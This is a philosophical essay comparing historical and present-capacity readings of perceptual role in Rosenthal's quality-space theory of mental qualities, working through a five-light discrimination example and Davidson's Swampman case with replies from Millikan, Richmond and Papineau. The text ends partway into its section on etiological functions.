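# Historical versus current perceptual role in fixing mental qualities

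## Mental qualities and two readings of perceptual role

A mental quality is the property of a perceptual state that lets a perceiver tell one perceptible property from others. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato is in a visual state with a reddish quality, and if she looked at a lime, her state would have a different quality. Philosophers disagree about what determines which quality a state has. Perceptual-role theories hold that it depends on the part the state plays in detecting stimuli and telling them apart. A state is reddish, on this view, because it is the kind of state by which a perceiver distinguishes red things from orange, pink and brown ones. A leading example is quality-space theory, which David Rosenthal has been developing since 1991.

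A state can play a role now, or it can have played one in the past, through evolution or learning. The difference hardly matters for an adult with ordinary eyesight, because her visual states support much the same discriminations today as they did while her visual system was taking shape. It matters in more unusual cases. Swampman, an imagined exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance, has no past. Some people and animals gain or lose the ability to tell certain colours apart. Engineers train neural networks on images and then stop further learning. In each case, reading "role" as past or present may lead to different answers about which qualities, if any, the states have.

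### Qualities, colours and consciousness

A tomato and the experience of it can both be called red, but in different senses, since nothing in a visual state has a red surface. In *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark (2000) marks the difference with a notation borrowed from Wilfrid Sellars, in which the tomato is red and the visual state is red*. Red* is the property of the internal state in virtue of which the tomato looks red. The starred properties share the colours' pattern of resemblance and difference, so red* is more like orange* than like green*, just as red is more like orange than like green.

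Rosenthal's definition has the same shape with more weight on what the property is good for. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, define mental qualities as the psychological properties in virtue of which a creature can distinguish among the properties that each of its senses gives it access to. Nothing in that definition mentions consciousness. (Rosenthal also holds that qualities represent the properties they correspond to, in what Berger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, call a way unique to them.)

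The omission is deliberate. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, argues from experiments that a reddish quality can occur without the person being conscious of it, which many philosophers take to be obviously impossible. In some of these experiments, people reported not seeing a stimulus masked by a second image, yet guessed its colour with better than 80 per cent accuracy. In another, Diana Raffman showed people adjacent colour patches that were either identical or differed by less than they could consciously notice. When a participant judged two patches to be the same, a disk appeared, and the participant adjusted its hue to match them. The settings shifted gradually with the wavelengths of the patches, although the participant had just called each pair identical, so participants were registering colour differences that they were not aware of.

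An opponent can say that this finer sorting is mere brain processing, with no mental quality involved. Rosenthal replies that if such processing were enough for unconscious discrimination, it would also be enough for conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would then contribute nothing. This is a good challenge but not a proof, because the opponent could hold that the two kinds of discrimination use different mechanisms. The dispute can stay open here because quality-space theory uses discriminations to determine which quality a state has, and leaves what makes a state conscious to a second theory. Rosenthal's own candidate for that second theory is that a state is conscious when one is aware, in a suitable way, of being in it. One can therefore ask whether a state is reddish or greenish without first deciding whether it is conscious.

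### How to build a quality space

To begin the construction, an experimenter picks a range of stimuli, say coloured lights, presents them in pairs and records whether the perceiver responds to the two differently. The response can be a spoken judgement, a forced choice that the perceiver believes to be a guess, or a response that an animal has learned to give to one stimulus and withhold from the other. This step already relies on the theory's main premise, that to tell two stimuli apart, a perceiver must be able to be in two different types of state, one for each. If both lights put her into the same type of state, she would have no basis for telling them apart.

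Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, says that two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person at a given time if she can tell that they differ, but would take them to be the same if they were physically any closer. Perceivers are inconsistent near the limit of their abilities, so in practice experimenters define a just noticeable difference (JND) statistically, by setting the share of trials, sometimes 50 per cent and sometimes more, on which the perceiver must notice the difference.

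The physical size of a JND varies. For lifted weights, *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre 2022) puts it at about 2 per cent of the weight, so a person can just tell 50 grams from 51 but needs 102 to notice a change from 100. Nineteenth-century psychologists hoped to find exact laws relating JNDs to physical magnitudes. Rosenthal's construction requires only that the perceiver reliably notices one difference and misses any smaller one, not that any such law holds.

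The experimenter can then start from any stimulus and repeatedly change it by the smallest noticeable amount, in every way that makes a noticeable difference. The results form a space in which each discriminable stimulus has a location relative to its neighbours. The number of dimensions is found from the results rather than set in advance. Colour turns out to have three: hue, saturation and brightness. Temperature seems to have one, running from cold to hot, even though several types of receptor contribute to sensing it. Young and colleagues use this to show that the space follows the perceiver's discriminations and not the underlying mechanisms. Physical differences between stimuli don't determine the layout either, since lights with quite different mixtures of wavelengths can be impossible to tell apart. Such lights, known as metamers, share a single location. The space ends where a further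 change produces something the perceiver cannot perceive.

The last step is to infer from this map of stimuli to the perceiver's states. If she can make all these discriminations, her states must differ in as many ways as she can distinguish the stimuli, and the best explanation of her success is that she has a set of mental qualities with a matching arrangement. The result is a quality space, an ordering in which each quality's relations to the others fix its location.

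Clark, who builds his spaces differently, gives an independent reason for accepting at least half of this inference. Sensory states lie on the route between the sense organs and behaviour. If two stimuli produced the same state somewhere along that route, and nothing bypassed that state, the information that they differed would be lost and the perceiver could never act on it. So the qualities must have at least as much structure as the discriminations. Clark admits that they could have more, and supposes that they don't only for the sake of parsimony. Rosenthal makes the stronger claim that the space captures every quality of the relevant kind that the individual can have.

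Building a colour space one JND at a time would be impractical, because people can distinguish millions of colours. Rosenthal presents the method as an account of what a quality is, and leaves faster statistical methods to psychologists.

### Five lights

A simplified example shows how the steps fit together. Five lights, A to E, increase in wavelength by equal amounts, and a perceiver has seen all ten pairs many times. In the table, "different" means that she tells the two lights apart on the required share of trials, and "same" means that she does not.

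| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | same | different | different | different |
| **B** | | same | different | different |
| **C** | | | different | different |
| **D** | | | | same |

She cannot tell A from B, B from C, or D from E. This does not mean that the members of each pair produce the same quality in her. If A and B produced the same quality, and B and C did too, then A and C would as well, but she can tell A from C.

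Rosenthal's way out comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and Berger, in *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, quotes the passage in which he adopts it. Two stimuli are perceptually the same only if they match all the same stimuli. D and E pass this test, because any light that she can tell from D she can also tell from E. A and B fail it. She cannot separate them side by side, but C gives them away, since she can tell C from A and cannot tell it from B. By this rule the five lights produce four qualities in her, one each for A, B and C and one that D and E share. (In the 2025 paper Rosenthal handles such cases a little differently. He adapts a device from Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, who models imprecise qualities as regions of a space instead of points, and he lets the regions overlap. B would then lie where the region for A and B meets the region for B and C.)

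The table also gives the distances between the lights. Based on these lights alone, A and C are one JND apart, because the one light between them matches both. C and D are also one JND apart, although the physical step between them is only half as large, because this perceiver is more acute in that part of the range. D is therefore two JNDs from A. The quality that C produces is then whatever property of her visual states enables her to tell C from its barely discriminable neighbours, A and D.

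The small space is also asymmetrical. A light fits between A and C and matches both, but no light does so between C and D, so flipping the space end to end would change the answers. Rosenthal relies on the same feature in real quality spaces. If a space is asymmetrical, reversing a person's colour qualities would change which stimuli they could tell apart, so a test would reveal the reversal, which philosophers have long imagined to be undetectable. Human colour space does seem to be asymmetrical. Berger notes that people with normal colour vision can distinguish more shades of bright, saturated yellow than of bright, saturated blue.

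### Discrimination or similarity

Clark describes a quality space as an ordering in which distance represents relative similarity, and he insists that it orders qualities, not stimuli. Orange's position between red and yellow has nothing to do with 600 nanometres lying between 580 and 620. Many physically different lights look orange, and there is no sense in which all of them lie between all the lights that look red and all those that look yellow. Even the same light can change in apparent colour. After a viewer spends a while in a field of red light, a stimulus they saw earlier will look greenish.

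Rosenthal reads this as a proposal to build the space from people's introspective judgements of how similar their own qualities are, and he objects for several reasons. An experimenter can present the same stimulus twice but cannot ensure that the same quality occurs twice. People are also slower and less accurate when they match colours by how the colours appear to them than when they simply match the colours of objects. And similarity is harder to judge when the colours are less alike. Orange is closer to red than to green, but it is hard to know even how to think about whether red is closer to turquoise than to forest green, and harder still to test a pigeon on it.

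Clark and Rosenthal are closer than this suggests. Clark too starts from a perceiver who matches and discriminates stimuli, and he uses the results to order the qualities. In one of his examples, which corresponds exactly to the position of B in the table, x matches y and y matches z, but x does not match z, so the quality of y has to go between the other two. Elsewhere in the same book, in a passage that Lyre quotes, he writes that the root relation in the senses is "not similarity, but difference". The two still disagree about evidence and about what gives a quality its identity. Clark also accepts judgements of relative similarity (x is more like y than like z) as evidence, while Rosenthal wants the theory to rely on JNDs alone. On Clark's account a quality gets its identity from its place in the whole order, while Rosenthal ties each quality to its nearest neighbours. The approach that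 Rosenthal is mainly worried about is still in use. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes recent work that defines the redness of red by its felt similarity to other colour experiences.

Lyre, a philosopher at Magdeburg, grants Rosenthal that JNDs can serve as units, but thinks that putting experiences in order requires similarity ratings, not just pairwise discriminations. In the table, the perceiver tells A from C, C from D and A from D, but these three answers of "different" don't place C between A and D. Lyre's own example is the colour circle. The spectrum runs in a line from violet to red, yet people experience violet and red as near neighbours, with purple in between.

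Rosenthal answers that a subjective appearance just is things seeming to one as they do when one perceives a certain type of stimulus. If JNDs order the stimuli, they thereby order the appearances. This explains why an order among stimuli would carry over to experience, but not where that order comes from, which was the harder part of the objection. He can answer that too, because he takes the similarity of two qualities to depend on the number of JNDs between the corresponding stimuli. C comes between A and D because it takes one step to get from A to C and another to get from C to D. In the toy case the wavelengths show which lights are neighbours, but with more lights one could do without them. If there are enough lights between C and D, a chain of matching pairs will connect the two, and the shortest such chain from A to D will run past C. Purple poses no special difficulty either, because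 purple lights are mixtures that an experimenter can vary in small steps, so a chain of JNDs leads from violet through purple to red and closes the circle.

So pairwise discriminations can order experiences if there are enough of them. Lyre's point is stronger for distance than for order. Ten JNDs among the blues might strike people as a smaller difference than ten among the yellows, and only something like a similarity rating could show this. Rosenthal replies that the number of JNDs is the only measure of similarity, which will persuade mainly those who already share his view of what qualities are.

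### A role now or a role then

Each construction starts from the same data, a perceiver's answers on a test. The table of five lights would be the same whether she was born with her acuity between C and D, acquired it through months of practice, or woke up with it this morning. The notion of a perceptual role is ambiguous here.

On the present-capacity view, a state's quality depends only on the discriminations it can support now, whether or not it is currently supporting any. The view is therefore compatible with cases where a person has her eyes shut and is not telling any lights apart, or where a person stares at a grey banana and may see it as slightly yellow although no yellow stimulus is present. In Berger's account of colour, the space maps a creature's dispositions to respond to stimuli, including ones it never meets.

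On the historical view, a state's quality depends on what it or its ancestors were selected or trained to respond to. The relevant history may be the individual's or the species'. On the individual version, the quality depends on what this perceiver's sensory system learned to use the state for. On the species version, it depends on the discriminations that helped her ancestors survive and reproduce, and so kept states of this kind in the population. Philosophers call a function that depends on past selection an etiological function. The two versions can conflict with each other and with the present-capacity view. For example, a professional wine taster makes distinctions that she learned at work and that none of her ancestors needed, so those distinctions help fix the qualities of her states on the individual version but not on the species version.

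Rosenthal's wording favours the view that current perceptual role fixes mental qualities. He defines a JND for an individual at a time, and he expects people's repertoires of qualities to differ slightly between individuals and over time because their discriminative abilities do. Berger mentions intoxication, alongside perceptual learning, as something that can change a person's quality space. Intoxication doesn't change a person's evolutionary history, so if it can change her quality space, that space can hardly depend on evolutionary history alone. A defender of the historical view would have to say that the drinker keeps her old qualities but makes poorer use of them, which is not how Rosenthal or Berger describes such changes.

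The testing conditions also suggest a current reading. Young and colleagues state that the construction relies on the best performance of the individual being tested, not on normal or typical conditions of perceiving. A historical theory would more naturally appeal to the conditions in which the ability evolved or in which the perceiver acquired it. The evidence for a historical reading is little more than vocabulary. Young and colleagues write of the discriminative "function" of perception, and in one place of its biological function, but no part of the construction depends on what perception evolved to do. Berger says explicitly that his own view is not functionalist in any teleological or adaptive sense, but he is discussing the colours of objects there, not the qualities of mental states, so the remark cannot settle how to read Rosenthal.

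The present-capacity view is the most natural reading of what Rosenthal writes, but he does not state it directly. His 2025 paper does not discuss creatures without a history, and a phrase such as "at a time" may reflect only a sensible way to run an experiment.

### Causing a quality and making it what it is

These papers do discuss a perceiver's history, but its role in them is easy to mistake. Rosenthal mentions that infants must learn to calibrate spatial information from one sense with that from another. Young and colleagues go further and make learning a test of the theory. They argue that when practice or maturation sharpens a perceiver's discriminations, her space of qualities grows to match. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which people who at first could not smell an odorant at all became able to detect and discriminate it after repeated exposure. But familiarity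 with a mixture of two odorants can also make the components harder to tell apart.

These are all claims about what caused a perceiver to have the qualities she has. The historical view claims instead that the past is part of what makes a quality the quality it is. A hot oven causes a loaf's crust to be crisp, but crispness is the same property however it was produced. Being a genuine banknote, by contrast, consists partly in having come from the right press, so even a perfect forgery is not genuine. Everyone in this debate can agree that history causes qualities. The question is whether history is only a cause of a reddish quality, as the oven is of crispness, or also part of what makes it that quality, as with a genuine banknote.

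Suppose that two perceivers give exactly the answers in the table and would also match on any further test, but one has always been able to tell C from D and the other learned to do it last year. If history is only a cause, they have the same qualities and acquired them in different ways. If history is part of what makes a quality what it is, their qualities may differ. Anyone who looked into the two perceivers' pasts could discover this difference, so it is not quite the undetectable difference that Rosenthal refuses to allow. But no test of discrimination could detect it, and his whole method rests on such tests.

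Studies of perceptual learning cannot decide between the two views just by showing that training changes what people can tell apart, because both views predict that. Cases are useful when a perceiver's history and her present abilities point to different qualities, or when one of the two is missing.

Artificial neural networks can supply such cases under controlled conditions. A network consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the activity of one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights, usually over many examples, to bring the network's outputs closer to some target. In a network that takes in images, sounds or other sensor data, the sensory encoder is the part that turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's embedding. One can treat an embedding as a point in a space with one dimension per number, much as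 Lyre treats the joint activity of *n* neurons as a point in *n*-dimensional space, and then ask which inputs lie close together and which far apart. Freezing a network means stopping all changes to its weights. A frozen network's training is over, but the network still processes inputs and can still separate any two that its weights allow it to separate.

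## Swampman and the argument for present capacities

The most direct way to separate a perceiver's history from her present abilities is to imagine a perceiver who has the abilities but no history. The American philosopher Donald Davidson described one in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements, and at the same moment, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles there.

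Davidson thought that Swampman still differed from him. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He means nothing by the word "house", because he did not learn the sound in circumstances that could give it a meaning. Davidson could not see how Swampman had any thoughts, though he added that Swampman only needed time to acquire a history of his own.

### What the case was for

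Davidson held that what people think and mean depends partly on how they came to think and speak as they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he introduced Swampman as a potential objection to this theory, which is historical but does not appeal to biological functions. He accepted the odd result and kept the theory. Other philosophers later used the case against teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on functions, usually etiological ones. Swampman's parts have no history of selection, so on the standard versions of teleosemantics they have no functions and his brain states represent nothing.

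Christopher Boorse had already used a creature like Swampman in a 1976 paper on functions. In 1984 Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics, imagined randomly moving molecules forming an exact double of the reader, and concluded that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears because its evolutionary history would be wrong. In *On Swampkinds*, first published in 1996, Millikan (2014) explains that Davidson cared about Swampman's missing personal development, while she cared about his missing ancestors. The individual and species versions of the historical view appeal to these two kinds of history, respectively. Swampman lacks both, so he is a problem for each version and cannot help anyone choose between them.

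Davidson and Millikan were writing about thought and meaning, so someone could accept their claims about Swampman's beliefs and still hold that a tomato produces a reddish quality in him.

### Swampman takes the test

Suppose that in this version of the case Davidson survives the lightning, so an experimenter can test him and Swampman in identical rooms with identical equipment. Suppose also that Davidson would give the answers in the table of five lights.

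She starts with C and D. The same light reaches the same kind of retina in each man, and the resulting signals pass through the same wiring to the same muscles. If neurons behave partly by chance, the probabilities are the same too, so both men will tend to answer "different" on the same share of trials, which is all a just noticeable difference requires. The same reasoning applies to the other nine pairs. Swampman's table is therefore the same as Davidson's, and Rosenthal's construction gives him the same four qualities, the same distances apart.

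The test doesn't require Swampman to understand the instructions. If Davidson is right, the word "different" means nothing when Swampman utters it, but the experimenter only needs him to utter it reliably more often when she shows C with D than when she shows C twice, as with an animal's trained response. The test doesn't require recognition either. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise anything because he had never encountered anything before, but a person can tell two lights apart when both are in view without having seen either before.

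A stricter defender of history could refuse to call this discrimination. Millikan holds that an organ is not an eye if it focuses light for no purpose, and that nothing determines whether Swampman is using his brain correctly. If he has no eyes, strictly speaking, perhaps he cannot succeed or fail at telling lights apart. Richmond (2025) answers this kind of argument well in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*. The patterns of behaviour that scientists set out to explain, such as an animal finding its way more often than chance would predict, remain even if scientists stop calling them successes in the evolutionary sense. With the five lights, the experimenter can score each answer against the wavelengths she used without having to ask what eyes are for.

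### Two arguments that he has Davidson's qualities

The matching tables suggest an argument, which can be called the capacity argument:

1. Swampman can make every discrimination that Davidson can make.
2. The qualities of a perceiver's states depend only on which discriminations the perceiver can make now.
3. So Swampman's states have the same qualities as Davidson's.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise is the present-capacity view itself. Someone who holds the historical view can argue instead that Swampman makes all the discriminations but has no mental qualities, so qualities must depend on something more than present discriminations. A defender of present capacities therefore needs a reason, independent of that view, to accept the second premise or the conclusion.

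Many philosophers find it plausible that what a person experiences at a given moment depends only on the physical state inside the person at that moment. Swampman begins in exactly the inner state Davidson was in. So if Davidson was conscious, Swampman is too, and a tomato looks to him just as it would have looked to Davidson. This brain-state argument does not rely on discrimination or on any theory of what qualities are. Anyone who thinks that history determines experience has to reject its first premise, as Fred Dretske did.

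The premise gets most of its support from a very strong intuition. It is hard to believe that Davidson could be in agony while a perfect duplicate, screaming in the next bed, felt nothing. Surgeons and drugs change people's experiences by changing their brains, but this evidence also fits the view that history matters as well, because nobody has ever changed a person's past while leaving the present brain as it was.

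The two arguments reach the same verdict about Swampman but differ on other cases. Suppose a robot has circuits in place of neurons and gives all of Davidson's answers on every test of discrimination. If the capacity argument is sound, the robot has Davidson's qualities. The brain-state argument does not apply to the robot, because its inner state is different from Davidson's. There are also cases where the brain-state argument applies but the capacity argument does not. In a passage that Byrne quotes in *Papineau on Sensory Experience* (2023), the philosopher David Papineau imagines a duplicate of his own brain forming by chance in interstellar space, together with a vat that sustains it, and running just as his brain does for some minutes. Papineau takes it to share all his experiences. But it has no eyes, and there are no two lights that it could tell apart. To credit it with a reddish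 quality, a defender of present capacities would have to count differences among the signals arriving at the brain as the stimuli, but Rosenthal does not build a quality space that way.

The brain-state argument also concerns only conscious qualities, whereas Rosenthal allows unconscious ones. In his view, a state is conscious when its subject is aware of it through a suitable thought about being in it. If Davidson was right that Swampman has no thoughts, Rosenthal's theories of mental qualities and consciousness together imply that Swampman starts out with all of Davidson's qualities but is conscious of none of them. Rosenthal could avoid this implication by rejecting Davidson's claim about thoughts. Still, the combination is coherent, so one can accept the capacity argument without accepting that Swampman's experience matches Davidson's.

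### An ability he has never used

When Swampman first appears, before he opens his eyes, he has never used his ability to tell C from D, but people normally distinguish having an ability from using it. Schellenberg, in *Perceptual Capacities*, applies this distinction to perception: being a perceiver means having certain discriminatory capacities, and perceiving means using them. Swampman has his ability before anyone shows him a light because of how his eyes and brain are made, just as a vase is fragile before anyone drops it because of how it is made.

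It is harder to decide which circumstances count when one asks what Swampman could do. Suppose he comes out of the swamp without glasses and is nearly blind without them. Millikan asks whether one may imagine him with glasses and, if so, whether one may also imagine him with a telescope, or with an electron microscope and a manual for using it. The same problem arises for the five lights. With an instrument that displays wavelengths as numbers, Swampman could tell D from E, and if that counted, the space would keep growing as instruments improved. Millikan thinks that only history can determine which circumstances count, because the conditions that matter are those under which a person's perceptual system was trained and tuned, and Swampman's never was.

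However, she is arguing against the idea that dispositions could settle what Swampman's thoughts refer to. That would require what she calls wide dispositions, which connect him to things in his surroundings, such as Davidson's wife. She grants that Swampman shares Davidson's narrow dispositions, which one can describe in terms of stimulation at the surface of the body and its effects inside. Narrow dispositions seem to be enough for telling lights apart, which depends on which patterns of light at the eye lead to different inner states. An instrument that turns wavelengths into numerals changes the light that reaches the eye, so it doesn't give its user any new narrow disposition.

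Millikan also points out that nothing about Swampman is normal or abnormal. He is neither tall nor short, since those words compare a person with a biological group and he doesn't belong to one. A theory that defined qualities by how a normal member of the species perceives would therefore not apply to him. Rosenthal and his colleagues avoid this problem because they use the individual's own best performance.

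### Does it matter what an imaginary creature would have?

Millikan's best-known reply to Swampman would apply even if everyone felt certain that he had a mind. It rests on what she calls real kinds, which are groups whose members are alike for a reason, so that studying a few teaches one a good deal about the rest. A chemistry student can learn about sulphur from one sample because all sulphur has the same inner structure. A biology student can also learn about a species of frog from one frog, even though the frogs vary in their genes and no particular set of genes makes an animal a member. They are alike because they inherited their genes from common ancestors and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Biologists accordingly define a species by descent. Karen Neander, another leading defender of teleosemantics, pointed out in 1996 that this definition excludes Swampman from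 the human species.

Davidson belongs to more than one real kind. He and Swampman share an exact inner constitution, so by examining Swampman one could discover that Davidson is tall and speaks French with an accent. Davidson and the reader are both human. But it doesn't follow that Swampman and the reader share a kind, and in Millikan's view they share none narrower than *physical object*. Molecule by molecule, one could pass from any possible swamp person to any other, and from there to starfish or the Eiffel Tower, without crossing a natural boundary. Beliefs and thoughts, she argues, are kinds of the historical sort, as *human* is. Swampman therefore has none, and if people feel strongly that he does, they are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to thinking in 1700 that there could be water without H2O. It was a natural thing to think, and it was false. (Papineau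 has defended a different reply, that a merely imaginary case is no threat to a theory of the actual world.)

This reply counts against Swampman having mental qualities only if those qualities are historical kinds too, and Millikan's examples suggest that many of his features are not. She accepts that Swampman probably has a salivation reflex, since Davidson has one and Swampman is his duplicate, but she denies that he has a native language, a birthplace or parents. The reply therefore depends on whether a reddish quality is more like the reflex or the native language. On Rosenthal's construction it seems more like the reflex, because an experimenter can work out an individual's quality space without knowing where the individual came from.

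Millikan objects to kinds of this sort because if a definition mentions only a role, anything that plays the role belongs to the kind, whatever it is made of, and nothing more follows empirically about the members. If we knew that a creature has the quality that C produces, we would know which lights it can tell apart and very little else. She is right that such a kind supports few generalisations across species, but that seems a modest drawback for a theory that builds a separate space for each individual and predicts that the spaces will differ.

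Neander also tried to explain why intuitions about Swampman mislead people. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the product of natural selection, so people get used to assigning functions to whatever looks designed, and they wrongly do the same with Swampman, who could never really exist. This plausibly explains why Swampman seems to have organs with functions. It doesn't affect the five lights case, because the claim that Swampman would give Davidson's answers is a prediction based on physics, not an intuition about minds.

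### Two laboratories

Richmond, a philosopher of science at Western University in Canada, thinks Millikan's reply succeeds against the usual form of the Swampman argument, which presents Swampman as an example of something that represents without a history. We can learn what a scientific kind is from an example only if the example belongs to that kind, and nobody has shown that Swampman does. Richmond proposes using Swampman instead to find out which features of real organisms our explanations rely on.

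His model is a lesson for a physics student who believes that quantum mechanics needs conscious observers. The teacher asks the student to imagine a universe without consciousness in which a physics laboratory pops into existence and runs a standard experiment. The usual explanations would still work there, so they don't depend on consciousness, and "observation" in physics should not be defined in terms of it. The absurdity of the imagined universe doesn't affect the argument. Scientists who study vision in frogs and toads reason similarly when they show the animals cardboard cutouts in place of prey. If an animal goes for the cardboard, the scientists learn which features of prey it responds to, and it would be silly to object that cardboard is not a real worm.

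Richmond imagines a blind trial in which one neuroscience laboratory receives Davidson, another receives Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both study how their subject navigates, remembers and tells stimuli apart. Richmond sees no way in which the team with Swampman would do worse. Its models would predict his behaviour equally well and reveal as much about how his brain produces it. If explanations that attribute representations work just as well for a subject with no selection history, they do not rely on that history. And if a scientific kind is whatever it has to be for explanations to work, as defenders of teleosemantics themselves say, representation should not be defined by selection history.

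Richmond is discussing representation, but the argument seems to suit mental qualities even better. Rosenthal introduces qualities as part of the best explanation of how a perceiver tells stimuli apart. A laboratory that drew up Swampman's table and inferred four qualities from it would explain his answers just as well as the other laboratory explained Davidson's. The capacity argument lacked a reason for its second premise that didn't simply restate the present-capacity view, and this provides one.

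Ablation studies, in which researchers remove part of a brain to see whether the animal can still do a task, suggest one way the argument could fail. Sometimes another area takes over the function of the missing one, so the animal's success doesn't show that the missing area had no role in the task. Something may similarly substitute for Swampman's missing history, perhaps his resemblance to an ordinary human, which the story stipulates. A laboratory that assumed its subject had typical human vision would be right about Swampman only by luck. Richmond answers that the resemblance is deliberate, just as the cutouts have to resemble prey closely enough to trigger the animal's usual response. A further answer for quality spaces is that the experimenter uses no data from other people, because she tests every pair of lights on the subject himself.

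Some defenders of teleosemantics count learning and other short processes as selection, and Swampman will have learned something within hours. Richmond suggests testing him sooner. The test with the five lights takes many trials, so he will acquire a little history during it, but his greater acuity between C and D is already present on the first trial, before any learning could have produced it.

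Richmond confines the argument to explanations of how a creature's physical organisation supports its abilities. If someone asks how the perceiver came to be more acute between C and D than between A and C, the answer for Davidson may well mention his ancestors or upbringing, but for Swampman the only answer is that it was a fluke. A defender of the historical view could insist that qualities belong in explanations of how abilities arose. The argument will also not persuade people who think they know what reddishness is from their own experience and see no reason to define it by its role in a science.

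The dispute might also be merely verbal. Millikan takes this worry seriously, and recalls William James's story of campers who argued about whether a man had "gone around" a squirrel that kept the tree trunk between them. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, reaches a similar conclusion about meaning. One notion of meaning depends on a system's present structure and another on its history, and which to use is "not so much a dilemma as a choice". That is reasonable for a technical term but less convincing for qualities, at least conscious ones, because whether a tomato looks any way at all to Swampman doesn't seem to be a matter of choice.

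### Qualities that represent nothing

If Swampman has a reddish quality, we may want to say that something seems red to him. But if something seems red to him, his state represents the world as being some way, and teleosemantics implies that none of his states do that. A defender of teleosemantics can deny that he has the experience at all, or can deny that having an experience requires representing something. Neander, in 1996, and Papineau, in a 2021 book, both allow for a conscious creature whose states represent nothing.

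Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, compares experiences to sentences. The marks that make up "Elvis once visited Paris" could have represented something else, or nothing. Similarly, he argues, an experience of yellow is an intrinsic state of a person, which they could be in whatever was happening around them. It represents yellow things because in our world it is regularly linked to them. The brain in space has the same experience without that link, so its experience represents no more than the words about Elvis would if the wind happened to trace them on a mountain on Mars.

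The brain is an easier case for Papineau than Swampman is. It never interacts with coloured things, whereas Swampman's inner states begin to vary with the colours around him, and to guide his behaviour, as soon as he opens his eyes. If such correlations were enough for representation, as Papineau's summary suggests, Swampman would start to represent almost at once. The view that he has experiences without content also requires the claim that representation depends on a history of selection.

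Byrne thinks Papineau has cut experience off from the world too completely. If the experience of a yellow ball is only an intrinsic property of the perceiver, it has no closer connection to yellow than to blue. Byrne also asks how such a view can describe seeing a yellow banana beside a yellow lemon. The perceiver has the properties that go with yellow, a curved shape and an oval shape, but nobody can have the first property twice, so it is unclear how the experience can include two yellow things. Mendelovici (2023), by contrast, agrees with Papineau in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* that experiences are intrinsic to the person who has them, but rejects his claim that they are not essentially representational in any interesting sense.

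Byrne also raises an objection about similarity, which Rosenthal can avoid. People experience blue as closer to purple than to green, although the light that blue surfaces reflect is physically more like the light from green ones. Papineau concludes that the similarity must lie inside the perceiver. Byrne replies that a scientist would then have to find a pattern of resemblances among the physical properties of people's brains that matches the pattern among colours, and he doubts that there is one. Rosenthal measures similarity in JNDs, so he needs no such pattern. But this also means that mental qualities on his account are not intrinsic in Papineau's sense, because they belong to a perceiver who can tell certain stimuli apart.

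### Qualities that represent colours

The construction of a quality space allows a theorist to say that Swampman has qualities that represent nothing. A table of "same" and "different" answers determines how the qualities are arranged, but it does not imply that any of them is about anything.

Berger and Rosenthal, however, have made representation part of their theory. They argue that because a quality is the property that enables someone to discriminate a particular shade of red from all other colours, it is natural to regard the quality as representing that shade. They hold that a mental quality of red is accurate if and only if it results from a corresponding instance of perceptible red, the red of a physical object. They also reject the idea that a quality is like paint, which one can identify first and then use to represent something, because they see no effective way to identify a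 quality apart from the perceptible property it goes with. If they are right, Swampman cannot have Davidson's reddish quality without its content.

They could drop the claim about representation, but this would undermine their paper's main purpose, which is to explain how people see things as dogs or as tomatoes. On their account, a quality that represents red, along with others that represent shape and size, leads the perceiver to apply a concept. Qualities without content could not guide the choice of concept in this way.

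Swampman does not come up in Berger and Rosenthal's paper. They would most naturally say that his qualities represent just what Davidson's do, and that this kind of representation does not depend on history. Other philosophers have proposed accounts of content that do not require a history. Bence Nanay, for example, ties what certain states represent to what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Berger and Rosenthal could even agree with Davidson that Swampman has no thoughts, since they say their theory is neutral among nearly all accounts of conceptual content, and some of those accounts require a history. On such an account, Swampman would see the red of a tomato accurately on his first morning, but he could not see the tomato as a tomato, because he would have no concepts.

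For this to work, their standard of accuracy must allow Swampman to be wrong. Suppose he looks at a white wall in red light and goes into the state that red walls produce in daylight. We need to explain why this state misrepresents the wall as red, rather than correctly representing it as either red or white-in-red-light. Teleosemantics was designed to answer such questions. On a typical version, the state represents what it has the function of responding to, so other causes count as errors. A present-capacity theorist could appeal to performance instead. Swampman can tell the white wall from a red one in daylight but not in red light, so perhaps a quality represents whatever produces it in the conditions in which he discriminates best. This proposal fits the way Rosenthal and his colleagues test people, and it doesn't appeal to the past.

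The rule about best performance doesn't cover every case. Suppose Swampman wears goggles that shift every wavelength slightly towards red before the light reaches his eyes. He might make as many discriminations as before, and as finely, but each of his inner states would now go with a different light. The rule doesn't determine whether his states are accurate with the goggles on or with them off. This raises Millikan's question about glasses and microscopes again, because what a state represents depends on what lies beyond the eye. Berger and Rosenthal could reply that only the unaided senses count, but they would then need a reason for drawing the line at the surface of the body. For Davidson, a historical theory can settle the matter by appeal to the conditions in which his visual system evolved and learned.

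## Theories on which selection or learning fixes the quality

The past can settle whether Davidson sees accurately with the goggles on only if it has given his visual states a function, which they can then perform well or badly. Biological functions offer a model. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the etiological account of functions, this is because pumping helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and reproduce, which is partly why there are hearts today, and the noise did not. On Neander's influential 1991 version of this account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an item's function is roughly to do whatever earlier items of its type did that added to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genes responsible for it.

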